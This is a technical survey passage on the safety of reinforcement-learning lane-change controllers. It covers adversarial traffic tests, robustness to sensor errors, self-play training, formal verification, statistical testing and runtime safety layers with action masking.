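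The result shows that a controller with a near-perfect record can have serious weaknesses that ordinary test drives do not reveal. It does not give a crash rate for real roads, because the experiment does not estimate the share $q$ of lane changes that take place in traffic like this. Such traffic would add about $0.906\,q$ to the crash rate, or nine crashes per million lane changes if $q$ were one in 100,000. The share is probably tiny, because real drivers do not coordinate in threes and have not practised against this controller. Some of the crashes may also have been the hostile cars' fault, since even at $\beta = 1$ they receive a higher reward for an illegal crash than for letting the controlled car through.

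The comparison with the rule is also limited to one DQN with a short training run, and a car-following experiment from the same year was more favorable to reinforcement learning. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a hostile lead car against two following policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating example driving. Neither policy had crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests. In 50,000 episodes each with the hostile car, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning policy crashed 16 times.

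All 16 of those crashes happened in tests that let the lead car reach 35 m/s. The policies had trained with lead cars at 17 to 30 m/s. The reinforcement-learning policy never crashed in tests within that range, or in tests that let the lead car slow to 12 m/s. Hostile behaviour by the lead car therefore made this policy fail only when the car could also exceed the training speeds. But the policy was only following a car in a straight line, which is a much simpler task than changing lanes.

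### Crashes that are the controlled car's fault

A crash that another driver forces on the controlled car is weak evidence of a mistake by the policy. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) therefore rewarded their hostile car only for crashes that were the controlled car's fault. They tested Nageshrao and colleagues' three-lane motorway policy, which includes a short-range safety check that can replace the policy's action.

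The team added one hostile car to the traffic and trained it for 100,000 episodes. The hostile car earned 1 point if the controlled car caused a crash without trying to avoid it, and 0.5 if the controlled car caused one despite braking hard or abandoning its lane change. It usually lost points if another car was at fault. The rear car was at fault in a rear-end crash, and a car changing lanes was at fault if it hit a car already in the target lane. If two cars entered the middle lane from opposite sides, most of the blame fell on the one coming from the left, as in Chinese traffic law.

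Zhang and colleagues then ran a million drives in each setting. The crashes that were the controlled car's fault were:

| Cars on the road | Ordinary traffic | With the hostile car | Of these, no attempt to avoid the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 821 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 500 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 473 |

In ordinary traffic, the controlled car had always tried to avoid the crash. Adding one car multiplied its at-fault crashes by 11 to 23, but it still caused a crash in only about one drive in a thousand. This is far below the 90.6% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the two studies differ in policy, road, number of hostile cars and safety check, so the gap can't be attributed to better-behaved traffic alone.

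"Socially acceptable" is also a generous label. The totals above leave out between 448 and 657 crashes per million drives in which the other car was at fault, although the paper's table includes them. Fault depends only on the moment just before impact, so the car behind could be blamed when another car cuts in too closely and then brakes. In the largest single group, 504 of the 1,172 crashes in the first row, two cars entered the middle lane at once, and the paper treats responsibility as shared.

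In the experiment, ordinary-looking moves by one neighbouring car led this policy into crashes it should have avoided. Zhang and colleagues trace some of these crashes to the reward, which gives −2 for any collision regardless of fault. In one case, the controlled car would have been hit from behind if it had braked. It abandoned a lane change and drove into the car ahead, because both crashes carried the same penalty.

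### Errors in what the policy observes

Distribution shift can also come from sensors. A policy trained on exact positions from a simulator receives slightly wrong ones on a real road. Small speed errors can also greatly change the gap needed for a safe lane change. With Krasowski and colleagues' constants, the safe gap for cutting in at 25 m/s grows from 21.6 m to 27.6 m if a rear car measured at 30 m/s is actually travelling at 32 m/s.

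The most detailed early experiments involve pedestrians rather than lane changes. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) trained a DQN to steer a small vehicle at 1 m/s past another moving agent, then gave it false positions for that agent. Collisions rose steeply as the errors grew, whether they were random or chosen to mislead the policy. In a second task, which was to balance a pole on a cart, random noise lowered the average score from 200 to 145. Errors chosen to mislead the policy lowered it to 105, although they were less than a sixth as large as the random noise.

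Their remedy leaves the trained network alone and changes how the controller picks an action. Instead of the highest Q-value at the observed position, it looks for the highest worst-case Q-value over all positions within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \,\in\, B(s_{\text{obs}},\,\epsilon)} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose cutting in has a Q-value of 5.5 at the other car's observed position but −2 if that car is slightly closer, while waiting stays between 3 and 4. Under the ordinary rule, the policy cuts in because 5.5 is the highest value at the observed position. Under the worst-case rule, it waits because the lowest value for waiting is 3, which is better than −2. Finding the exact minimum takes too long, so Everett and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. This took 1.85 ms per decision, compared with 0.30 ms for the plain network, and is easily fast enough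 for a policy that decides once a second.

The worst-case rule prevented many of the added collisions and restored the full score of 200 in the pole task, but it can make the vehicle too cautious. In the pedestrian task, the reward dropped sharply once $\epsilon$ passed about 0.2, and at 2.0 the vehicle ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. This happens partly because very cautious moves lead to situations the network did not see in training, where its Q-values are unreliable. The guarantee covers the network's output for a range of inputs but does not correct inaccurate Q-values, so it helps when a position is misread but not when other drivers behave in unfamiliar ways.

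*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that input errors and denser traffic make each other's effects worse. With very small input errors, all the driving policies coped with a change in density, so a test that changed only the density would have missed the problem. With errors three times as large, the PPO policy and two other standard ones did worse in the denser traffic. With still larger errors, the success rate of one of the more robust methods in the denser traffic fell from about 80% to below 10%.

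### Changes in density and driver style

Traffic density changes which situations a good policy meets. In an example from *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025), good policies drive fast on a nearly empty road but slowly on a packed one, where fast driving leads to collisions. A policy trained only on the empty road has therefore seen few of the slow, crowded situations it would have to handle on the packed one.

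The measured effects of unfamiliar traffic range from none to severe. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), success rates stayed the same at traffic densities above and below the training density. That system's lower-level controller has built-in safety constraints, so the result doesn't carry over to a plain policy. The system was less robust to narrower lanes, where cars sometimes got stuck during lane changes. Tomashevskiy's 2026 study of a budget-based monitor also measured collision rates under changing density.

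Small changes in driver style seem to do little harm. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) made all the simulated human drivers up to 10% more aggressive or calmer without retraining the policy. Traffic speed, road capacity and the share of cars driving in platoons all changed by less than 5%, and the number of lane changes by about 4% at most. These results measure traffic flow and are little evidence about crashes. The altered drivers also still followed the IDM and MOBIL formulas with slightly different constants, so they differ in kind from a driver who speeds up to close a gap.

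### Training in self-play traffic

The main response to this problem is to train in more varied traffic. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive every car, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of driving in the simulator Gigaflow. The training randomises the weights in each driver's reward, so some drivers put avoiding collisions above almost everything else and others take more risks.

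The resulting policy beat earlier methods on three benchmarks with recorded human drivers, although it had never trained on human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, put the distance at more than 3 million km and add that the test used self-play. The figure therefore describes driving among copies of the policy, the kind of traffic it trained in.

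Distelzweig and colleagues measured this effect by training policies through self-play, without Gigaflow's randomised rewards, and testing them in 1,000 busy scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The policy with the simpler reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars. That higher rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps, or about 317 years of driving. IDM cars are predictable and keep to their lanes, so the policy more likely struggled because they were unfamiliar than because they were difficult. The team credits Gigaflow's randomised rewards with narrowing this gap, but using them took ten days of training and created the new problem of tuning the range of rewards to draw from.

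A cheaper option is to add a little human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward may behave in ways that people cannot predict. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small network to imitate human drivers and then penalise the self-play policy for straying too far from it. They tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each:

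| Training | At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers | Collisions among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human data | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Replayed human drivers only | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% |

With the human data, the policies had about two thirds fewer at-fault collisions, kept longer gaps and avoided cutting in. The share of collisions with a speed change above 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the cars left the road in 1.2% to 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. The last row of the table shows the same pattern as earlier results, with the policy trained on replayed drivers doing best among replayed drivers and worse in other traffic.

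A rate of 0.6% per nine-second scene amounts to one at-fault collision every 25 minutes. The rate would probably be lower in real driving, because a replayed car never brakes for the controlled car, but 0.6% is still far too high for a public road. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was 2.1% to 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results would transfer to real roads.

It is also unclear whether self-play itself matters. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in a mix of replayed and IDM traffic. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even though its policies trained for twice as many updates. Much of the benefit may come from mixed traffic of any sort.

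Varying how the cars handle during training also helps. Sisask and colleagues randomly changed each simulated car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the policy the size of the change. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using synthetic maps and cars that all handle alike, although Sisask and colleagues describe Gigaflow's cars as differing in steering and acceleration.

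Sisask and colleagues want to use such a policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but conclude that its collision rate is still too high. Their models had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and scored lower on the same benchmarks. The models also assume perfect knowledge of every nearby object. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that most earlier self-play results share some form of this simplification, because those policies take lists of objects as input instead of camera images.

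The Tartu policy relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. In 11% of the 56 failures the team reviewed on Waymo scenes, it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In a separate test of 128 turns that began in the wrong lane, it reached the correct lane in all but one. However, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which leaves the driver in the next lane very little time to make room.

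## Why it is hard to prove or test the policy safe in advance

The Tartu team found the late lane changes by running the policy and looking at where it failed. Engineers want to know that no such failures remain before a car goes on the road. This is hard to prove because a proof about the network alone has to cover an enormous number of cases, and a proof about whole drives also needs a model of how other drivers behave. Testing takes millions of lane changes to show that crashes are rare, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the policy.

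### Searching the network for forbidden outputs

A verifier is a program that searches a region of possible inputs for one that makes the network produce a forbidden output. For a lane-change policy, the region might contain every situation in which a faster car is close behind in the left lane, and the forbidden output would be giving "change left" the highest Q-value. Any such input the verifier finds is a counterexample that engineers can study. If the verifier shows that there is none, the property holds for every input in the region, including those that no test would have tried.

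*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes both the input region and the forbidden output with linear inequalities. This is awkward for lane changing, because the safe distance depends on the squares of the speeds. Suppose the controlled car drives at 24 to 25 m/s and the car behind in the next lane at 30 to 31 m/s. With Krasowski and colleagues' constants, gaps below 21.6 m are too short at all these speeds, so one search covers them. Gaps between 21.6 m and 26.7 m are too short at only some of these speeds, so they need further searches over narrower speed ranges.

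Each search is hard because the network's neurons can be in so many combinations of states. Most policy networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input if it is positive ("active") and zero if it is negative ("inactive"). Once the verifier fixes which neurons are active, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can check it quickly. But $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible combinations, so a modest network with three layers of 128 neurons, or 384 in total, has about $4 \times 10^{115}$.

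A cleverer method can skip most combinations, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on all networks would also be fast on a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a condition with the three parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

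$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

Each condition's result is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these results, so its output can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, exploits this by delaying the split into cases. Their smallest example has one input and two neurons. The first neuron receives the input, the second receives its negative, and the network adds the two neurons' outputs. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives a network output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one violation at a time. It sets the network's output to 0.5, then the first neuron's output, then that neuron's input, and finally the network's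 input to the same value. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. Reluplex has found a valid input without trying any of the four combinations.

It also narrows the range of values that each neuron can take. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up by the same team, explains that this often shows that a neuron is always active or always inactive, so it needs no splitting. In the original experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

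Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proof succeeded for all 42 networks to which the property applied and took an average of 11 minutes per network. A property about distant, slower aircraft took 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. These 41 proofs needed about 37,000 splits each, a tiny fraction of the $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible combinations. For speed, the team used rounded arithmetic, which does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

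A lane-change network with 384 neurons is only slightly larger than the aircraft networks, but those were easier to verify because they had fewer inputs. Their designers had reduced seven inputs to five by training a separate network for each combination of the other two. Krasowski and colleagues' policy has 16 inputs, and a region such as "every situation with too short a gap" covers a wide range of values for most of them, which leaves more neurons undecided. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

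### From one decision to a whole drive

A network proven never to choose "change left" when the gap is too short could still cause a crash by braking too late or speeding up towards a closing gap. Each action also changes the situation the network faces next, so a proof about a whole drive has to cover the network and the traffic together over many decisions.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes the usual method, reachability analysis. The program starts with a box (a range for each variable) that contains all the starting situations. It works out which actions the controller could choose in that box, uses a model of the vehicles' motion to compute where those actions lead, encloses the result in one or more new boxes, and repeats. If no box includes a collision, the controller is safe for the number of steps computed. If all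 the boxes of one step also lie within those of the step before, later steps can't reach any new situations, and the controller is safe indefinitely.

The boxes also include situations that cannot occur, and this excess can grow with each step. Consider a controller that keeps a desired gap to the car ahead. Let $e$ be the gap error in metres and $w$ the speed at which the gap grows, with one step per second:

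$$e_{k+1} = e_k + w_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = -0.5\,e_k$$

This controller works, and any error dies out. If $e$ starts within ±2 m and $w$ within ±1 m/s, the largest possible errors are:

| Step | True largest gap error | Largest gap error in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 1 | 3 m | 3 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 5 | 0.75 m | 10.25 m |

If the desired gap is 10 m, the true gap never falls below 7 m, but the box includes a collision by the fifth step. The box is too large because it stores the range of each variable separately. After the first step, a gap that is 3 m too long is always shrinking at 1 m/s, but the box also includes a gap that is 3 m too long and still growing.

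Smaller boxes reduce the excess, but far more of them are needed. Dividing each of 16 inputs into ten intervals makes $10^{16}$ boxes. Kresse and colleagues add that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it in every case. A failed proof may therefore mean either that the controller is unsafe or that the boxes were too coarse.

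The boxes also widen because of real uncertainty about what other drivers will do. If a driver may do anything between braking at 8 m/s² and accelerating at 3 m/s², the car could be anywhere along a 22 m stretch of road after two seconds, and along almost 50 m after three. Assuming narrower limits makes a proof easier to find, but the proof does not cover drivers who exceed them. An exact formula such as the IDM would remove this uncertainty, but the proof would then hold only for drivers who behave as the formula predicts.

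### What "safe" has to mean

A proof also needs an exact definition of "safe", and "no collisions" is too strict. A car standing in a traffic jam cannot stop another driver from running into the back of it, and a car with others on both sides may have no escape if one of them swerves. Kresse and colleagues use the term "losing set" for the states from which a collision is unavoidable. If other drivers may make any physically possible move, almost every situation in dense traffic belongs to the losing set, so no policy could be proved safe under this definition.

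A usable definition of safety limits what other drivers may do, or counts only the collisions that the controlled car causes. For lane changing, it could require the controlled car to enter a lane only when the gaps ahead and behind are at least the safe distance, and to keep a safe distance afterwards. The guarantee would hold only while the other cars stay in their lanes and brake no harder than an agreed limit. It would not cover the cars that forced their way in during Yan and colleagues' tests. A proof cannot show how often real drivers break these conditions, so that has to be measured from traffic data.

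### How many crash-free lane changes are enough

Testing needs no analysis of the network. Let $p$ be the probability of a crash in one lane change, and suppose the policy completes $n$ independent lane changes without one. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest crash probability still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

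If a policy makes n lane changes in testing without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand crash-free lane changes therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million crash-free lane changes. Even that rate isn't especially strict, because a million cars that each changed lanes ten times a day would have about ten crashes a day.

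At ten lane changes an hour, 3 million lane changes would take 34 years of non-stop driving on real roads. In a simulator, 3 million twelve-second drives add up to 1.1 years of driving time, which is feasible on many computers at once. But the policy has to be considerably safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true crash rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing the 3 million without a crash. If the rate is ten times lower, the chance is 74%. If one crash occurs, the required number of lane changes rises to about 4.7 million.

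Retraining produces a different policy, so the old policy's test record is no longer evidence that the new one is safe. Engineers who retrain a policy to fix the cause of a crash therefore have to start testing again from the beginning.

The rule of three also assumes that the test traffic resembles the traffic on the road. Chen and colleagues' policy had a near-perfect record until it encountered hostile cars. Katz and colleagues make a related objection to the 1.5 million simulated encounters that earlier engineers used to test the aircraft system. Even if the system had passed every one, its failure rate could still be as high as two in a million under the rule of three, and it could still give faulty advice for inputs between those tested.

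### Making dangerous moments more frequent

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) distinguishes the shortage of crashes in driving data from the better-known problem of having too many variables. Engineers can compress many inputs into fewer, but crashes remain just as rare in the data.

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent, then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this. Suppose the driver behind speeds up to close the gap in one lane change in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of these cases. The crash rate is then one in a million lane changes. In an accelerated test, the driver behind closes the gap in one lane change in ten, so a crash occurs about once in a thousand lane changes. Because this manoeuvre is 1,000 times more common in the test than in real traffic, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is still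 one in a million.

Feng, Sun and colleagues developed a version of this approach in "Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (Nature, 2023). They use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to create dangerous moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the training leaves out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand a reaction. According to the team's poster on the workshop site Agents4AD, this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. Taken at face value, that would reduce 3 million lane changes to between 30 and 3,000. The team also used augmented reality to test a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks.

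The correction is accurate only if the traffic model is. If drivers actually close the gap in one lane change in 1,000, the true crash rate in the example is one in 100,000, but the test still gives one in a million. More test drives do not reduce this error. If the model gives a manoeuvre zero probability, the test never includes it. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a page from one of the study's funders, says the real-world data for Mcity's simulations comes from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Driving at city intersections is a poor guide to how motorway drivers react to a merging car.

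The speed-up also depends on the car under test. Engineers use simplified models of the car to decide which moments are dangerous, but a moment that is dangerous for a model may be harmless for the real policy. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this by combining several models and adjusting their weights to fit the car under test. It demonstrates the method on overtaking.

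### What verification can handle in 2026

Researchers have proved complete control loops safe, but mostly for very small systems. In an early example, *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learned policy that moves through a grid of 36 cells while an adversary tries to collide with it.

Kresse and colleagues also repair a controller that fails the proof. Their method, ReachECO, uses a special kind of network that converts exactly into a logic circuit and assigns one fixed action to each small cell of the input space. This avoids the very large number of cases that ReLU networks create. When a box leads to a collision, the program looks for another action that keeps the car safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the car safe for one step longer.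 Once it has a safe continuation for every failure, it searches for a single controller that satisfies all these requirements. It then changes only the cells concerned and resumes the proof from the earliest step affected.

On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car ahead. This took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the collision states. Kresse and colleagues also tried retraining the controllers on counterexamples from other verifiers. Both versions of this method eventually passed when given the losing set in advance, but they changed 97% and 48% of the controller's behaviour, compared with 8% for ReachECO given the same information. The task has only two variables, the gap and the relative speed, and the car ahead drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover cases where that car brakes.

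In a second task, a simulated car completed 1,000 sample drives without a violation. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the sample drives missed a real danger or the analysis raised a false alarm because its boxes were too coarse. They name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

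Conformal reachability accepts a statistical guarantee in exchange for handling unknown dynamics. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, first train a network to predict how the system moves. They compare its predictions with 1,000 real trajectories and compute margins wide enough to contain a new trajectory with probability $1-\alpha$. Then they check 2,000 further starting states and count how often the prediction, including its margins, stays clear of every unsafe state. If $V$ is the number that pass out of $N$, the probability of a safe run is at least

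$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound cannot exceed 0.83 even if all 2,000 pass. This still permits one unsafe run in six. Reducing that to one in a million would take at least a million trajectories for the margins and, with this formula, about 7 trillion starting states. A sharper formula along the lines of the rule of three would need about 14 million. The guarantee is also an average over starting states, with the same weakness as a limit on average cost.

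One of the seven test tasks is lane following with no other traffic. The state consists of the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading and its speed, which starts at 9 to 13 km/h. The policy network has two layers of 12 neurons. The method also improved the verified safety of a simulated robot car with 72 inputs, so it can handle larger systems than most exact proofs can. Like the simulated policies of earlier chapters, it assumes perfect knowledge of the current state. On the drone tasks, two rival methods also got good safety guarantees, but only because their drones learned to barely move.

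### Checking one lane change at a time

Much of this difficulty comes from having to check the policy in every possible situation in advance. A runtime monitor only has to check whether the lane change the policy proposes now, from the current positions and speeds, could lead to a collision in the next few seconds.

The monitor has far fewer cases to check in the network. If it knows the state exactly, every neuron has a definite value, and a single pass gives the policy's choice. Sensor errors turn each input into a small range, but most neurons may still stay on one side of zero. If ten of the 384 neurons could fall on either side, there are 1,024 combinations instead of $4 \times 10^{115}$.

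Everett and colleagues avoid even these combinations in their worst-case rule by enclosing the output of each undecided neuron between two parallel lines. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. At $z = 0$ the neuron outputs 0, but the lines allow any value from 0 to 0.75. This gap shrinks as the range of inputs narrows, so the approximation works best close to a single observed state.

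A monitor that checks only the proposed manoeuvre, for example by set-based prediction, does not need to analyse the network, and it remains valid after retraining. It still depends on a definition of "safe", accurate sensors and assumed limits on what other drivers may do. However, it predicts only a few seconds of traffic, so the range of positions other vehicles could reach has less time to grow.

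The monitor needs to look beyond the next step. Kresse and colleagues point out that a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast for braking to prevent a collision later. The monitor should therefore approve a lane change only if the car can still reach safety afterwards, whatever the policy proposes next.

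## Checking a lane change against everything nearby cars could do

The strictest runtime monitors allow a lane change only if the controlled car would not cause a collision, whatever permitted movements nearby cars make. Krasowski and colleagues built one at the Technical University of Munich in 2020 as a safety layer around a PPO policy. The layer predicts every position that neighbouring cars could occupy in the next few seconds and plans a path for each command the policy might output. It then removes the commands whose paths could meet another car. If no command is left, a verified cruise control takes over.

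The 2020 study builds on *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (2018), in which Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues trained a deep Q-network with 13 inputs on simulated motorways. Their monitor used braking distances to decide which actions to remove. The policy learned its task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. But a monitor that can only remove actions gives no protection when every action fails the check. The 2020 study added the cruise control for that case. It also added set-based prediction and recorded traffic.

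### Every position another car could reach

A planner usually predicts the most likely path of each neighbouring car, or assigns probabilities to several paths. If a driver does something the planner didn't predict, a manoeuvre that looked safe can end in a crash. Set-based prediction computes the whole region that each car could occupy at each moment, given limits on its motion. In SPOT, the Munich team's prediction tool, these limits come from physics and traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway.

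Along a single lane, the calculation is short. Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ and can neither brake nor accelerate at more than $a$. After $t$ seconds, and as long as it has not stopped, its distance from its starting point lies between

$$vt - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

The stretch of road it might occupy is therefore $at^2$ long, plus the length of the car. For a car at 30 m/s, two limits that later studies from the same group use give:

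| Time ahead | Stretch with a limit of 8 m/s² | Stretch with a limit of 12 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 1.3 m | 1.9 m |
| 1.6 s | 20 m | 31 m |
| 2.7 s | 58 m | 87 m |

The monitor compares these regions with the controlled car's planned positions separately for each short time interval, because two cars can safely use the same piece of road at different times.

If the assumed limits on nearby cars' behaviour are too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover some real drivers, but if they are too wide, the monitor blocks usable gaps. Krasowski and colleagues suggest checking the limits against recorded behaviour to see whether anyone left the predicted region. This can show that the limits are wrong, but it can't rule out drivers more extreme than those recorded.

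### From a command to a checked path

The safety layer first discards commands that make no sense, such as changing left from the leftmost lane. The remaining commands do not specify where the car will be at each moment, so a planner generates many candidate paths by varying the duration (from 0.2 to 2.7 seconds), the final speed and the sideways position. It then discards paths that the car could not physically drive. If the path for a command overlaps another car's predicted region in any interval, the command counts as unsafe.

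A plan can avoid any overlap for 2.7 seconds and still make a later collision unavoidable. For example, suppose the controlled car is 30 m behind another car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The controlled car plans to hold its speed for 2.7 seconds, but the car ahead immediately brakes as hard as it can. After 2.7 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 0.8 m and the car ahead has slowed to 8.4 m/s. The controlled car is still travelling at 30 m/s and can no longer brake in time to avoid hitting it.

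The safety layer catches this by adding full braking to the end of every path. In the example, the controlled car needs another 56 m to stop after the 2.7 seconds, while the car ahead needs 4 m. The extended path overlaps the other car's region, so the layer rejects it. When both cars have the same speed $v$ and the same brakes, holding speed for $t$ seconds before braking requires a gap of $vt$. That is 81 m for 2.7 seconds and 6 m for the shortest path, which lasts 0.2 seconds. The planned driving time has the same effect as the reaction time in the safe-distance formula.

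This braking section serves only to show that the planned path ends in an invariably safe state, meaning one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car never drives it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument for why this protects the car beyond the planning horizon. An action is provably safe if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one provably safe action. A car that starts in such a state can therefore keep choosing provably safe actions for the whole drive. In the lane-change monitor, the verified cruise control supplies the safe action whenever all the policy's commands fail the check.

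The argument has two conditions. The first is that the car starts in a safe state, since there may be no safe first step if another driver has just cut in too closely. The second concerns the cars behind, because no position on an open road is always safe if they may do anything physically possible. Researchers therefore usually settle for "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions that other drivers cause. In the 2020 study, the controlled car must respect the safe distance to a follower when it changes lanes, and the follower is responsible for keeping that distance afterward.

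### Removing the rejected commands

Action masking sets the policy's probability for every rejected command to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for every safe action } a$$

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 60% to "change left", 30% to "continue" and 10% to "change right". If "change left" fails the check, masking removes it and rescales the other two to 75% and 25%. In a deep Q-network, masking restricts both the choice of action and the learning target to safe actions, as in constrained Q-learning.

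Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking leaves PPO's training objective unchanged because the network's output for a permitted command is the same with and without the mask. This is true of the raw outputs but not of the rescaled probabilities. If an update moves the raw values to 50%, 40% and 10%, the raw probability of "continue" rises by a third, from 30% to 40%, but its rescaled probability rises only from 75% to 80%. PPO's 20% limit would clip the raw change but not the rescaled one.

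The 2022 survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes two other ways to keep unsafe actions from the car. Action replacement lets the policy choose freely and swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or the fallback. Action projection swaps it for the closest safe action. Projection suits steering angles and accelerations, but "change left" and "change right" have no obvious distance between them. Replacement takes less computation than masking because the monitor only has to check the proposed action and have one safe substitute ready, while masking requires it to check every command before the policy chooses.

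### Results with and without the safety layer

For the 2020 experiment, the team used 5.1 hours of the highD motorway recordings, with 80% of the scenarios for training and 20% for testing. They trained two kinds of network. One, with three layers of 128 neurons, saw only the current situation. The other was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which can retain information from earlier moments, such as whether a neighbouring car has been speeding up. Each kind was trained once with the safety layer and once without it, and the team then tested the policies in both modes:

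| Safety layer in training | Safety layer in testing | Network | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| No | No | LSTM | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Without memory | 0% | 75.4% |
| Yes | Yes | LSTM | 0% | 87.5% |
| No | Yes | Both | 0% | 87% |
| Yes | No | Without memory | 27% | 62% lower than without the layer |
| Yes | No | LSTM | 23% | 25% lower than without the layer |

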